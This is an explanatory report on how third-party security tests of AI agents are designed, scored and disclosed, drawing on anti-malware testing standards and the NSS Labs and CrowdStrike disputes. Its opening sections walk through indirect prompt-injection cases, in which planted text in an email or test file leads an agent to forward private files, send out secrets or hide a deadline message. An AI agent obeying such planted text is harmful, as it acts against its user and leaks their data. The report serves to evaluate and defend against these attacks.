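# Credible and Reproducible Third-Party Security Tests of AI Agents

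## What an agent-security comparison measures

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it use tools and act over several steps, such as reading a mailbox, searching the web, editing files, running commands and sending payments. The software around the model, including its prompts, tools, memory, permissions and the loop that keeps it running, is called the harness, or scaffold. Agents read a lot of material written by strangers, who can plant instructions in it to try to make the agent act against its user. An agent-security comparison tests several models, agents or protective products against such attacks and reports how often the attacks work. Universities, AI developers, test laboratories and security companies now publish these comparisons. Their figures for the same model can differ so much that they mean little until the reader knows exactly what each tester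 tested.

### From an email to a harm

An assistant has access to a user's mailbox and documents, and the user asks it to summarise today's email. The harness sends the model that request, standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request to run the function that reads the inbox. The harness runs the function and returns the contents. In one message, a sender the user has never met tells any assistant reading it to forward the files in the contracts folder to an outside address. The model receives this text in the same stream as the user's request. If the model treats the text as an instruction, its next two tool calls open the folder and send the files. The user still gets a summary, perhaps a good one, but the files have been sent to the outside address.

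This is an indirect prompt injection, an attack that reaches the agent through content it reads, such as a web page, an email or a file. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also calls it "agent hijacking", for instance in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Lakera, a company that sells AI security software, says language models are vulnerable because they follow instructions in ordinary language, which is also what makes them useful, and cannot distinguish instructions from data.

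Attacks on other kinds of agent work the same way. In *How We Evaluate Model Risk*, Hofer, Fischer and Baader describe a coding agent that a user asks to repair a failing test. A comment in the test file, addressed to automated agents, presents a command as a routine setup step. The agent runs it and sends the project's file of secrets to an outside server. Attacks can also cause harm without stealing data. In one scenario from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the paper on the competition that CAISI discusses, the injected text tells an email agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user misses the deadline, although nothing leaves the mailbox.

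A tester turns such a story into a measurement by writing it down as a scenario, which consists of one user task, one environment and one attacker goal. The configuration is the exact combination of model version, harness version, settings, tools, permissions and safeguards under test. A run is one execution of a configuration on one scenario. A judge, which may be a program, a model or a person, decides whether the attacker reached the goal, and the attack success rate is the share of runs in which the attacker did. Some testers instead report the share of scenarios in which the attacker reached the goal within a stated attempt budget, which is the number of tries allowed per scenario. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the planted text after seeing how the configuration responds.

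An agent can achieve a low attack success rate by refusing to open any email, so testers also need to measure benign task completion and count false positives. Benign task completion is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent finishes correctly. False positives are cases where a safeguard blocks legitimate activity or flags it as an attack.

### A model, an agent or a product

The attack on the mailbox could have failed at several points. The model might have ignored the planted paragraph. The harness might have denied permission to send attachments, or asked the user first. A separate security product might have detected private files being sent to an unknown address. Testers can test any of these defenses, and different people need the results of each test.

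A developer choosing a model for an agent wants to know which one is hardest to fool, other things being equal. Hofer and colleagues, who work at the security company Snyk, keep other things equal by defining four "archetypes" (a chatbot, a coding agent, a human-resources agent and a personal assistant), each with its own tools, instructions and data, and changing only the model. The human-resources agent's salary tool, for example, returns the record of whichever employee the caller asks for, with no authorisation check, so only the model's refusal can stop an attacker from getting salary data. This isolates the effect of the model, but it also makes the score a poor guide to what would happen at a company whose payroll software checks who is asking.

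Lakera's Backbone Breaker Benchmark, built with the UK AI Security Institute, includes even less of the agent. It freezes an agent at one moment of an attack and tests only the model call in which the attack succeeds or fails. Lakera argues that simulations of whole agents are too complex to reproduce or scale. Hofer and colleagues object that grading one call misses harmful calls made several steps later, or the same damage done with a different tool. Both points look right. Removing more of the agent makes a test easier to repeat but leaves out more of the attack.

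The best-known models also appear on *FrontierBreach*, a leaderboard from PromptArmor, another security company. It ranks 22 models on office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. Attack success rates range from 2.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for xAI's Grok 4.5.

Someone choosing a browser for an office can't pick the model and harness separately, so they need a test of the complete agent as sold, including the vendor's permissions and safeguards. The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* covers seven browsers with built-in agents, in the latest stable versions of early 2026. The same-origin policy keeps one open website from reading another, and the paper reports that four of the seven browsers gave attackers a way around it. The team carried out a working attack on ChatGPT Atlas and found the right conditions for one in Chrome with Gemini,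 Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. Firefox's AI Mode was not among the four, although the team ran it with Claude too. The browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer, which a ranking of models could not have shown.

A company that can't easily change the agent it already runs may instead buy a filter, gateway or monitor to put around it. The company needs to know how much harm the product prevents beyond what the agent would have avoided anyway. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* compares such products using 32 scenarios that test them at the input, at the output and at the point where an AI system retrieves documents.

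The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include security vendors and testers, adopted its *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) on 2 September 2026, according to its *Documents* page. Two rules in the June draft distinguish product tests from other tests. An attack normally counts as a valid test case only if it succeeds when the product is absent or switched off. If the model refuses the malicious instruction by itself, the tester records a model refusal and gives the product no credit.

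### Why a score does not transfer

Under those two rules, a product's prevention rate depends on the agent's model as well as on the product. Suppose a tester has 1,000 attacks, and 400 of them succeed against the model without the product. The product stops 360 of the 400, a prevention rate of 90%. A buyer then uses the product with a stronger model, against which only 50 of the same attacks succeed. If those 50 include the 40 that the product missed, it stops only 10 of them, or 20%. If they include none of the 40, it stops all 50. So a product that scored 90% with the first model could score anywhere from 20% to 100% with the second.

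Model scores travel no better. In August 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published the results of a comparison it had commissioned from the testing company Trajectory Labs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) pits Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against OpenAI's Codex on 72 scenarios, with ten runs of each. Two of the models also appear on PromptArmor's leaderboard:

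| Model | PromptArmor's office tasks | Coding agent with permission checks off | Coding agent with automatic checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | 0.09% (average for Anthropic's latest models) | 0% |

All three attack success rates for GPT-5.6 Sol are accurate, but they come from different test setups. The last two columns differ because of the permission mode, since the model and the attacks stayed the same. The gap between PromptArmor's column and the others can't be attributed to any one cause, because the tasks, attacks and reasoning effort all differ. PromptArmor ran every model at medium effort, while Trajectory Labs ran GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum and the Claude models at high.

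It is unclear whether the commissioned comparison measures the models or the deployed agents. Trajectory Labs gave both agents the same browser connection, which it had built itself, instead of the extensions that Anthropic and OpenAI supply. Anthropic therefore advises readers to treat the results as a measurement of the underlying model, not of all the safeguards in a given deployment. But the permission modes are safeguards in the harness, and Anthropic's headline claim is about one of them. The test is best read as a hybrid, because it used the real harnesses but left out the browser extensions that many users would have.

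According to AMTSO's draft, test results may not transfer across model providers or releases, and the same model may behave differently depending on its host, tools, permissions and memory.

### What it means to reproduce a result

"Reproducible" can mean several things, some much harder to achieve than others. The easiest is repeating the analysis. For example, someone could confirm the 5.83% success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol with automatic checks on by obtaining the logs of all 720 runs, applying the same scoring rules and again counting 42 successes. This catches arithmetic errors and runs that the tester dropped without saying so, but not faults in the runs themselves.

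Rerunning the test means running the same scenarios again on the same configuration. Agents are non-deterministic, so the same input can lead to a different action the next time. A good rerun therefore produces a figure close to the original but seldom identical. AMTSO asks testers to repeat runs where this matters, to report the spread of outcomes instead of a single pass or fail, and to document the model version, sampling settings, tools and permissions, which others need to rerun the test.

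It is harder still to reach the same conclusion with a new test, in which another tester uses different scenarios and attacks. In the table, PromptArmor and Trajectory Labs report very different success rates for attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, but Claude Opus 5 does better than it in both comparisons, so that ordering has some support beyond one set of scenarios. The zero for Claude Code's automatic checks has less support. Within three weeks of its publication, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described a targeted attack on the same model and mode that worked in three of five runs, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. Five runs are far too few to estimate a rate, but one success is enough to show that the zero held for those 72 scenarios and not for attacks in general.

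A test can give the same result on every rerun and still be biased. If a tester collects attacks that worked on one company's agent last year, runs them against that agent and a rival's, and publishes every file, anyone who repeats the test will find the rival ahead, because each rerun uses the same biased choice of attacks. In real cases, the bias is harder to identify. The attacks in the commissioned comparison were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older Anthropic model. That might have hurt the newer Claude models, if they share its weaknesses. Or it might have hurt GPT-5.6 Sol, because CAISI reports that attacks developed against more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, and not the other way around. Running the same 72 scenarios again would not show which model was disadvantaged.

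Honest tests can be impossible to rerun. In the competition that CAISI analysed, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models and broke every model at least once. Nobody can reassemble that crowd with the same knowledge and ideas. Commercial agents also change while they are being tested. Anthropic notes in a footnote that OpenAI had released a new version of Codex's automatic checks the week before, which could alter the results. *Agent Security RFI* describes even individual weaknesses in agents as harder to reproduce reliably than those in ordinary software, and harder to confirm as fixed.

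Credibility is broader than reproducibility. A result is credible when a reader has good reason to think it supports the claim someone makes with it. A successful rerun is one such reason. Another is a test plan that states the purpose, subjects, method, scoring, funding and disputes policy. The tester fixes this plan before testing so that nobody can choose the rules after seeing the scores.

### Who ran the test and who paid

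In a developer test, a company tests its own model or agent, as Anthropic did when it attacked Claude Code internally before turning to outsiders. In a third-party test, an organisation tests a model or agent it did not make. In a sponsored test, a party with an interest in the result paid for or commissioned the work. These labels can overlap. The Trajectory Labs comparison was a third-party test, but it was also sponsored, because Anthropic commissioned it and had a product in it.

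Older parts of the security industry have a convention for disclosing sponsorship. In *Single Product Tests and Reviews*, the antivirus laboratory AV-Comparatives prints "Commissioned by" and the sponsor's name under the title of a commissioned review, and SecureIQLab describes its methodology as non-commissioned. Testers without a sponsor can still have a commercial interest in the results, since Snyk, Lakera and PromptArmor all sell security to the people who read their rankings.

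A sponsored result can be true, but on its own it is weaker evidence than an independent one. The software developer Simon Willison, who has long warned about prompt injection, responded to Anthropic's figures the day after they appeared. Willison (2026) agreed that automatic checks are better than asking people to approve every action, and would have loved to believe that Anthropic had solved the problem. But he wanted more independent confirmation, and he described an attack through a malicious software package that no version of the checks seemed likely to stop.

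## How anti-malware testers agree the rules before a test

An independent test is weak evidence if a vendor that did badly can show that the tester set up its product wrongly. Makers and testers of antivirus software have argued about such complaints for years. AMTSO's procedure for handling them is a detailed precedent for agent testers, though it includes some mistakes to avoid.

### From principles to a protocol

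AMTSO dates from 2008. *AV Testing Body Approves New Guidelines for Anti-Malware Products* (Prince, 2010) describes its purpose as making malware testing more reliable and accurate. According to the trade publication eWeek, AMTSO's first publications came out of discussions among more than 40 security experts, product testers and members of the media. One of these publications, the *Fundamental Principles of Testing*, required testers to confirm that their samples were malicious and to run their tests openly.

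Many testers adopted the principles, but a laboratory could endorse openness and still let a vendor find out from the published report that its product had been tested. In 2017, after "several recent controversies in published tests" (Jacob, 2017, *AMTSO Membership Approves Major Step Forward in Testing Standards*), AMTSO's members backed a draft standard with specific procedures, which laboratories piloted that summer. Members approved the first version, the *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (AMTSO, 2018), on 22 May 2018.

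The current version of AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* is 1.3. The previous version, 1.2, dates from 2019. In a compliance report on a test by the laboratory MRG Effitas, AMTSO (2025) breaks version 1.3 down into 49 criteria, nearly all of which match a clause in version 1.2. AMTSO calls the standard "living" and promises a rolling review every six months, but version 1.3 was already in use in January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT came out.

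Vendors played a large part in writing the rules. Of the 15 people in the working group for version 1.2, ten worked for security companies whose products laboratories test, and only two worked for the established laboratories AV-Comparatives and SE Labs. The standard accordingly gives vendors many rights, but it also allows a tester to include a product over its maker's objection.

### From the test plan to the compliance check

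The tester first writes a test plan. It has to state basics such as the method and scoring, along with the threats, the start date, the product settings and the source of the attack samples. AMTSO's *Test Plan Template and Usage Directions* (2020) adds funding, conflicts of interest and enough detail for a vendor to reasonably rebuild the test environment in its own laboratory. Vendors should learn why the samples are relevant, but not which ones the tester will use. AMTSO usually posts the plan on its website and points out that this lets vendors and anyone else interested object to a flaw in the design before there are any scores to defend.

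Under version 1.2, the tester must notify every vendor at least five business days and at most two months before the test starts. AMTSO counts only Monday to Thursday as business days, so the minimum is a little over a week. Posting the plan on AMTSO's website counts as notice even if the vendor never sees it. The checklist for version 1.3 mentions "time line requirements" without giving a figure, and in practice the notice can be shorter. AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) lists notice on Wednesday 20 May and a start on Tuesday 26 May, which is only three business days under the 2019 Monday-to-Thursday definition. AMTSO still confirmed the test as compliant, so either version 1.3 has a shorter minimum or the assessor allowed the shorter notice.

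A tester can refuse a vendor's request to leave its product out, unless the test plan offers vendors an opt-out. Testers don't have to offer one. If they had to grant every request, vendors who expected to do badly could withdraw, and the remaining scores would make the whole market look better than it is. In the 2025 MRG Effitas test, Trend Micro opted out late. It objected to the choice of product after the dispute phase and asked the laboratory to drop it under the opt-out policy. MRG Effitas agreed, and the revised report covered seven vendors. Readers cannot tell from the seven remaining scores whether Trend Micro's product had scored badly.

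Any vendor whose product is in the test can become a "participant" at no extra charge. Participants sign an attestation, disclose certain facts about their product and answer the tester's questions within five business days. In return, they may check how the tester configured their product, and AMTSO publishes their comments on the results. The other vendors are "included", which means that their products go through the same test but they may comment only on why they declined to participate. Most vendors decline to participate. In MRG Effitas's 2026 test, Avast and Avira became participants, while six others, including Microsoft and ESET, did not. AMTSO's *AppEsteem UwS Handling Certification 2024 (series)* (2024) lists five participants and 19 included vendors.

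A participant can audit its configuration through logs, screenshots, videos or access to the test environment. If a product behaves very strangely, the tester must try to contact the vendor before calling the product defective. Examples in version 1.2 are a product that won't install and a detection rate that falls from 90% one month to 0% the next. A slightly worse score or an ordinary bug doesn't qualify. Version 1.2 applies this rule to every vendor in the test, but the checklist for version 1.3 mentions only participants, who would have been two of the eight vendors in the 2026 test.

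The tester then collates the results and may show them to vendors. It doesn't have to offer a dispute service, but it can offer one to everyone, to participants only, or only to clients who pay for consultancy, as long as the test plan makes the policy clear. Restricting access can change a ranking. Suppose two products each stop 96 of 100 attacks, but faulty equipment leads the laboratory to record 92 for both. If only one vendor can see the evidence and dispute it, that vendor's score returns to 96 while its equally good rival stays at 92. Vendors also have no reason to report attacks that the laboratory wrongly recorded as stopped, so disputes tend to raise scores.

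Vendors can comment publicly, first on the test plan and then on the results, and the tester may reply once to each comment. For MRG Effitas's 2026 test, comments on the results opened on 24 August, the day of publication, and closed on 1 September. Early readers therefore saw the scores before vendors had finished raising objections.

Finally, the tester attests in writing that it treated all products equally and disclosed its funding and conflicts of interest. AMTSO checks the test against its criteria and posts the outcome beside the plan and the comments. Its assessors have some discretion. The report on an earlier MRG Effitas test lacked the required link to the test plan, but AMTSO (2018) still confirmed the test as compliant because readers could find the plan through AMTSO's website.

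### Special versions and changes during a test

A "golden sample" is a version of a product that its vendor has built to be as good as possible, or to do especially well in a certain kind of test, and does not distribute to ordinary users. A tester who unknowingly uses one is testing a different version from the one users get, even if the test follows every other rule.

AMTSO handles this mainly through disclosure. Participants must tell the tester about any material, non-routine difference between the tested product and the one typical customers get. They must also disclose features that interfere with accurate testing, such as code that treats a file differently because its name or folder matches one that testers use. Participants can mark some of these disclosures as confidential, so the tester may not be able to share them with readers.

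A separate rule forbids every vendor in the test, participant or not, from revising its product during a test it knows about with the "specific intent" of affecting the result. Forbidden changes include adding a feature that appears only in tests or tuning one to a known test environment. Routine updates and general improvements for users are still allowed. Some cases are hard to judge. A vendor that blocks a new attack on the third day of a test may be protecting its customers, its score, or both, and outsiders can't tell which from the update alone.

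Enforcement is weak. Only participants make the disclosures about special versions, and most vendors aren't participants. The version 1.3 checklist covers whether the tester offered participants the chance to attest, but not whether their attestations were true. In *Why we cannot tolerate unethical behavior in the anti-malware industry*, AMTSO's board argued for revoking certifications that dishonest vendors had already earned and exposing those vendors publicly. Commenters on a forum that reposted the statement asked why testers don't simply download the version everyone else uses. Downloading that version is a good solution for software that runs on the tester's own machine, and it doesn't depend on anyone's honesty.

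### What the final report has to disclose

Version 1.2 has a long list of disclosures for the published results. The main ones are:

- the name and version of each product, and how the tester obtained it and its licence
- who funded the test, including any departure from the funding described in the plan
- material conflicts of interest of the tester, the vendors and anyone who commissioned the test, and whether the commissioning party supplied or chose any attacks
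- other services the tester sells that a vendor in the test could have bought
- anything else that bears on fairness, such as one vendor's earlier access to the samples, along with the participants' non-confidential disclosures
- the test plan, the dates and a method detailed enough for an experienced tester to run a similar test
- the scores, with a clear note beside them if the tester restricted access to disputes and only some vendors took part
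- the terms on which others may use the results, and a link to AMTSO's page for the test

The checklist for version 1.3 also covers funding, conflicts and related services. It has no criterion for how the tester obtained the products. This omission is odd, because a golden sample usually reaches the tester as a copy supplied by the vendor.

### What compliance leaves open

AMTSO says in the standard that it does not assure the accuracy of test results. An assessor can confirm that the tester published a scoring method without judging whether the method is sound. A laboratory could pass with a test of 100 obsolete attacks if it announced its selection policy, notified everyone and treated all products equally.

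Compliance therefore gives limited protection against a biased sponsor. In *Reader beware when test results are used in marketing*, AMTSO warns that vendors may look for a "friendly" laboratory whose method or choice of samples guarantees them a good result. It presents the standard as good protection, but that protection consists largely of disclosure. Readers can discount a score if they know that the winner paid for the test and picked the attacks, but people who see only the winner's advertisement will not know to do so. For this reason, participants must promise to use their best efforts to link to the compliance page whenever they cite the test.

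If a tester withdraws a test from the compliance process and never publishes it, AMTSO removes the test's notice and plan from its website. Someone could therefore run several tests and publish only the most flattering one, and later readers would find no trace of the others on the site. A permanent register of announced tests, including abandoned ones, would fix this with little effort.

### Whether advance notice helps vendors tune their products

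A vendor that receives a test plan learns who will test its product, roughly when, and against what kinds of attack. Before the test, it could make its default settings stricter or write rules against the kinds of tricks the laboratory tends to use.

AMTSO answers that testers must notify all vendors at about the same time, so that none gets a head start, and that they keep the actual samples back. A tester who would rather not reveal the start date can give a range of up to three months. Notice also lets vendors catch real mistakes. At AMTSO's request, a team compared one laboratory's test with the draft standard. It found that the laboratory had not properly notified all the vendors, and concluded that the report would have been more accurate if it had followed the draft. After the testing company NSS Labs made antitrust allegations in a lawsuit, Batchelder replied as AMTSO's president,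 in *AMTSO rejects baseless allegations*, that the standard does not tolerate "fitted" results or undisclosed advantages for vendors who pay more.

This answers the charge of favouritism well and the concern about setup errors fairly well, but it is weaker on tuning. The reviewers based their opinion on a comparison of one test with a draft, which can't show whether advance notice makes scores more accurate or just higher. If every vendor tunes its product equally well, the ranking may still be right even though all the scores are higher than customers' results would be. A tester could measure the effect by repeating part of the test some weeks later, unannounced, on newly bought copies.

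### SecureIQLab's test of AI security products

SecureIQLab's planned 2026 test of AI security products shows how the protocol works outside antivirus software. The laboratory wrote its plan for version 1.3 of the standard and listed 18 candidate products, including Google's Model Armor, Cloudflare's Firewall for AI and Lakera, listed under the security company Check Point. AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), the public entry for the test, dates the notice to 23 March and the start to 4 April, three days later than the start date in the plan. That start date was for setup. SecureIQLab scheduled the main testing from 18 May, eight weeks after the notice, disputes from 22 June and publication on 20 July. The standard's minimum notice is therefore a poor guide to how long vendors have to prepare.

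Of the 32 scenarios, eight cover the model's input, 13 cover its output and three cover documents that the system retrieves. The other eight test for false positives, using legitimate requests that resemble attacks, such as security training material that quotes a prompt injection, or a 16-digit number that isn't a payment card. This is a sensible proportion, since a filter that blocks everything would fail all eight.

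SecureIQLab left out standalone firewalls for agents and for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools. One scenario, "excessive agency", covers unsafe use of plugins, but the laboratory says it is not meant to evaluate the full software that runs an agent. The test mostly covers filters around chat and document-search applications, so a buyer could learn little from a high score about whether the product could stop an email assistant from forwarding a contracts folder.

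Each product starts with the settings its vendor recommends, without custom rules, and SecureIQLab discloses any departure from them. That leaves vendors less room for special tuning, although they still choose their own defaults. A product earns 100% for an attack that it both blocks and logs, 75% for blocking without a useful log, 25% for logging without blocking, and nothing otherwise. Before any weighting, a product that stops half the attacks and logs all of them would score 62.5%, while one that stops 80% and logs none would score 60% and rank lower. An organisation with staff to investigate alerts might agree with that order, but a buyer who mistakes the score for a prevention rate would choose the product that stops fewer attacks.

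Other parts of the plan are too vague for an outsider to repeat the test. SecureIQLab promises to weight results by "risk impact and enterprise relevance" but gives no weights. It runs each case several times but doesn't say how many. Most scenarios are described only by a one-sentence objective, and readers who want details have to contact the laboratory. The scoring table for security covers only threats, so it is unclear how much a wrongly blocked request lowers a product's score. All of this may comply with the standard, which requires only an overview of the scoring.

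SecureIQLab says the test is independently funded, but it also sells vendors the right to use their results in marketing, which a vendor is more likely to buy after a good score. Every participating vendor receives its own scorecard and has two weeks to dispute it with evidence. The laboratory retests only where it confirms a configuration error, applies any change in scoring to all vendors and makes the final decision. These terms are fairer than a dispute service for paying clients. The weak point is SecureIQLab's promise not to modify results after it publishes the final reports, because a laboratory that later discovers its own mistake needs some way to correct it openly.

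SecureIQLab considers a vendor's request to withdraw only if the product is out of scope or not yet generally available, or if the laboratory decides that publishing the result would not serve the public interest. The report lists a vendor that withdraws before testing as "Participant, not tested", and one that withdraws afterward as "Tested, not published". The second label is clearly better than leaving the vendor out of the report, because readers can see that an unpublished score exists.

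### What changes when the product is a hosted agent

Much of the protocol can apply to agents unchanged, including the written plan, equal notice, disclosure of funding and conflicts of interest, and the tester's freedom to refuse a withdrawal. In the comparison of Claude Code and Codex that Anthropic commissioned, these rules would have entitled OpenAI to become a participant for free, check how Trajectory Labs had connected Codex to a browser, and publish its objections beside the result. They would also have allowed Anthropic, as the paying party, to formally act as the tester, with Trajectory Labs as its subcontractor. Anthropic would then have had to treat OpenAI's product the same way as its own.

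For agents, the rule on anomalies should require testers to investigate surprisingly good results as well as bad ones. A broken antivirus product usually misses attacks and scores badly, so its vendor complains. But a broken agent may get a perfect score, which no vendor will dispute. For example, if the agent's connection to the mailbox has failed, it never reads the planted email, and the attack success rate is 0%. Testers should therefore also check that the agent could still do its ordinary work in the same runs.

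Anti-malware testers have long had to deal with products that change during a test. AMTSO's *Best Practices for Testing in-the-Cloud Security Products* (2009) covered antivirus software that relies on remote servers, and under the later standard a tester should have a policy for version numbers that change or aren't available. Hosted agents make this harder because their most important part, the model, runs on the vendor's computers. The vendor can alter the model or its safeguards without changing the name that customers see, so a version number in the report is not enough. The tester should record the time and the reported model identifier for every run, and alternate between agents instead of testing one in May and the next in June. The standard gives an example of a timing disclosure, in which all products were exposed to each threat within a two-hour window. Repeating a small set of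 control scenarios at the start and end would also help, because a large shift in those results would suggest that something had changed, though not what.

The golden sample rule needs the biggest revision. Downloading the public version gives no protection if the vendor can recognise the tester's account and apply stricter filters to it. The vendor also receives the text of each attack when the tester runs it, and could block that attack before the next run. The current wording might allow this as a general improvement, since other customers would benefit. Testers can make both tactics harder by using ordinary paid accounts that don't reveal the laboratory's name, and by keeping some attacks back until the last days of the test. Participants should attest that the test accounts received no special treatment, and should report and date every change to the model or safeguards during the test.

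Disputes also need a different kind of evidence. If a vendor has replaced the model by the time it challenges a score, the tester can't settle the dispute by rerunning the attack. The tester needs to have recorded everything the agent read, every tool call it made and everything those tools returned during the original run.

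## Who pays, who supplies the product and who may publish

AMTSO's procedure helps only when testers and vendors agree to follow it. From 2017 to 2019, NSS Labs, a testing company in Texas, and CrowdStrike, which sells the security software Falcon, disagreed over whether NSS could test Falcon without permission, how it had obtained a copy and whether it could publish the score. Their dispute and a related antitrust suit produced two court rulings, but neither court decided whether the test was accurate.

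### NSS Labs against CrowdStrike

In April 2016 CrowdStrike hired NSS to test Falcon privately. CrowdStrike disliked the work and complained, among other things, that the tests treated legitimate programs such as Skype as malicious, according to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019). While they were discussing a third round, NSS announced that it would also include Falcon in a public comparison.

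CrowdStrike declined to take part in a test by NSS Labs. According to SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Vs NSS Labs, Round 2*, NSS replied that a product good enough to sell is good enough to test. NSS tried to buy CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, but CrowdStrike blocked the sale, so NSS found another company to buy it. When CrowdStrike discovered that company's account, it disconnected the account from the cloud service Falcon relies on, and the test stopped partway.

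CrowdStrike sued on 10 February 2017, four days before NSS was due to publish. It alleged that NSS had broken their contract, obtained the software through a "sham transaction" and misappropriated trade secrets, and it asked for an order stopping publication. In *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc*, the US District Court for the District of Delaware refused. At this early stage a court asks whether the plaintiff is likely to win, and the judge thought CrowdStrike was not:

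- The contract barred NSS from using confidential information from the private test in a public one, but the judge was not convinced that NSS had done so.
- CrowdStrike's standard terms prohibited "any competitive analysis", but nothing showed that NSS knew of the buyer's contract. If anyone had broken that contract, it was the buyer.
- NSS had only observed from outside how Falcon handled attacks, and its report revealed no trade secrets.

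The judge also reasoned that CrowdStrike could publicly rebut a wrong score, whereas NSS's business would be in jeopardy if every vendor that questioned a test could block it.

NSS published on 14 February. Falcon scored 74.17%, while three other newer products scored above 99%. NSS said that it had not counted the unfinished parts as zero, and that Falcon had missed attacks before the disconnection. But it conceded that the final rating might have been different if the test had finished, according to SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Sues NSS Labs to Prevent Publication of Test Results* (2017). CrowdStrike's more damaging objection was that all of Falcon's prevention features had been off, as ChannelWeb's *CrowdStrike and Malwarebytes slam NSS Labs AV report* reported at the time.

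In a confidential settlement in May 2019, NSS retracted the results, apologised and stated that Falcon "was not properly configured with prevention capabilities enabled". A statement made to end a lawsuit is weaker evidence than a court's finding, but this one is believable because it matches a specific claim that CrowdStrike had made two years earlier. The Delaware judge had described NSS's results as "likely true and legitimately obtained data", and the "likely true" part now looks wrong. The ruling itself is easier to defend, since it relied heavily on CrowdStrike's freedom to answer. Checking Falcon's settings jointly before the test would have cost everyone far less than the lawsuit.

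### The antitrust suit

By then NSS had filed its own suit, in September 2018, against CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and AMTSO. It alleged that vendors had conspired to boycott any tester that rejected AMTSO's standard, and had written licence terms to prevent comparative tests. It also alleged that advance notice of a test let vendors cheat. Its best evidence was an email in which a Symantec employee told AMTSO's members that Symantec would not deal with testers that didn't follow the standard. The settlement removed CrowdStrike from the case, but the other defendants continued to contest it.

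In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019), the US Department of Justice sided with NSS on one narrow point. American law exempts standards bodies from the strictest antitrust rule, under which a court condemns certain agreements without examining their effect on the market. The exemption applies only to bodies that balance the interests of the groups involved. The department urged the court not to assume that AMTSO met this condition, because AMTSO had admitted that vendors outnumbered testers among its members. The department took no position on whether there had been a conspiracy.

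In *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed every claim on 13 August 2019. The judge took the facts in the complaint as true and found that they fell well short of a violation. Nothing connected ESET to a conspiracy, and ESET had voted against the standard. The standard was voluntary, and NSS was still testing without it. NSS had not stated how much of the market the defendants controlled. The judge left open whether AMTSO qualified for the exemption and allowed NSS to amend its complaint.

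Accounts of what came next differ. SearchSecurity's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET* says NSS dropped the suit instead of amending its complaint. According to Wilson Sonsini (2019), the law firm that defended Symantec, NSS filed an amended complaint in October, the defendants again asked the court to dismiss it, and NSS withdrew on 3 December, the day before its response was due. The law firm's account is more detailed and probably right. NSS withdrew "without prejudice", which left it free to sue again, and credited AMTSO with becoming "more fair and balanced" (NSS Labs, 2019). An AMTSO board member called the suit "disruptive, expensive, and without merit".

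So the alleged boycott remains an allegation, and no court ruled on whether advance notice helps vendors cheat.

NSS had meanwhile adopted a policy its chief executive called "promote, not demote", and its 2019 comparison blacked out the names of vendors with low scores. Whatever its motive, the policy gave those vendors little reason to sue, because nobody could connect them to their scores. But buyers could no longer tell which products to avoid, which was the information they most needed.

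### Licences that forbid publishing a test

CrowdStrike's ban on competitive analysis had many predecessors. Lawyers call a ban on publishing benchmark results a "DeWitt clause", after David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In the early 1980s, DeWitt's benchmark made Oracle's database look slow, so Oracle forbade its customers to publish such results without permission.

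Network Associates, which then made McAfee antivirus software, told customers not to publish reviews or benchmark results without its consent. It invoked the rule against a magazine that had published an unfavorable review of its firewall, and New York's attorney general sued. In January 2003 a state court prohibited the wording because Network Associates had listed the ban among "rules and regulations", which could mislead customers into thinking that the law prevented them from publishing a review. The court did not hold that all such bans were invalid.

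The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 goes further and, as the Delaware court described it, voids terms in form contracts that restrict customers from assessing a product's performance. The court cited the Act to show that the public has an interest in such assessments, but did not use it to strike down CrowdStrike's terms. A laboratory that has negotiated its own contract with a vendor can't rely on a law about form contracts.

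Vendors of hosted agents have a simpler remedy than a lawsuit because they can close the tester's account, much as CrowdStrike did. Before starting, a tester should therefore check whether the terms of each model and agent forbid publishing comparisons or trying to bypass safeguards. A broad ban on bypassing safeguards might cover a prompt injection test. The tester should keep a dated copy of the terms and ask for written permission where they are unclear. The permission need not identify the test account.

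### Attacks that come from a vendor

Cylance, an early seller of malware detection based on machine learning, argued that most independent tests favored older companies. In AV-TEST's December 2015 comparison, it scored 5.5 out of 6 for protection and its rival Sophos scored 6, according to Sophos' *Thoughts on comparative testing* (2016). *Cylance outshines competition in AV testing stakes* (Barker, 2017) reported that in AV-TEST's February 2017 results, Cylance scored more than 97%, against an average of 42% for five established vendors, including Sophos. Both results could be accurate, because the same laboratory can find a narrow or a wide gap depending on the malware and the method. Readers therefore need to know who chose the malware and method, as well as who ran the test.

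Sophos had an interest too. Its post criticising Cylance also promoted an "independent" comparison, using malware only minutes old, that Sophos had asked MRG Effitas to run.

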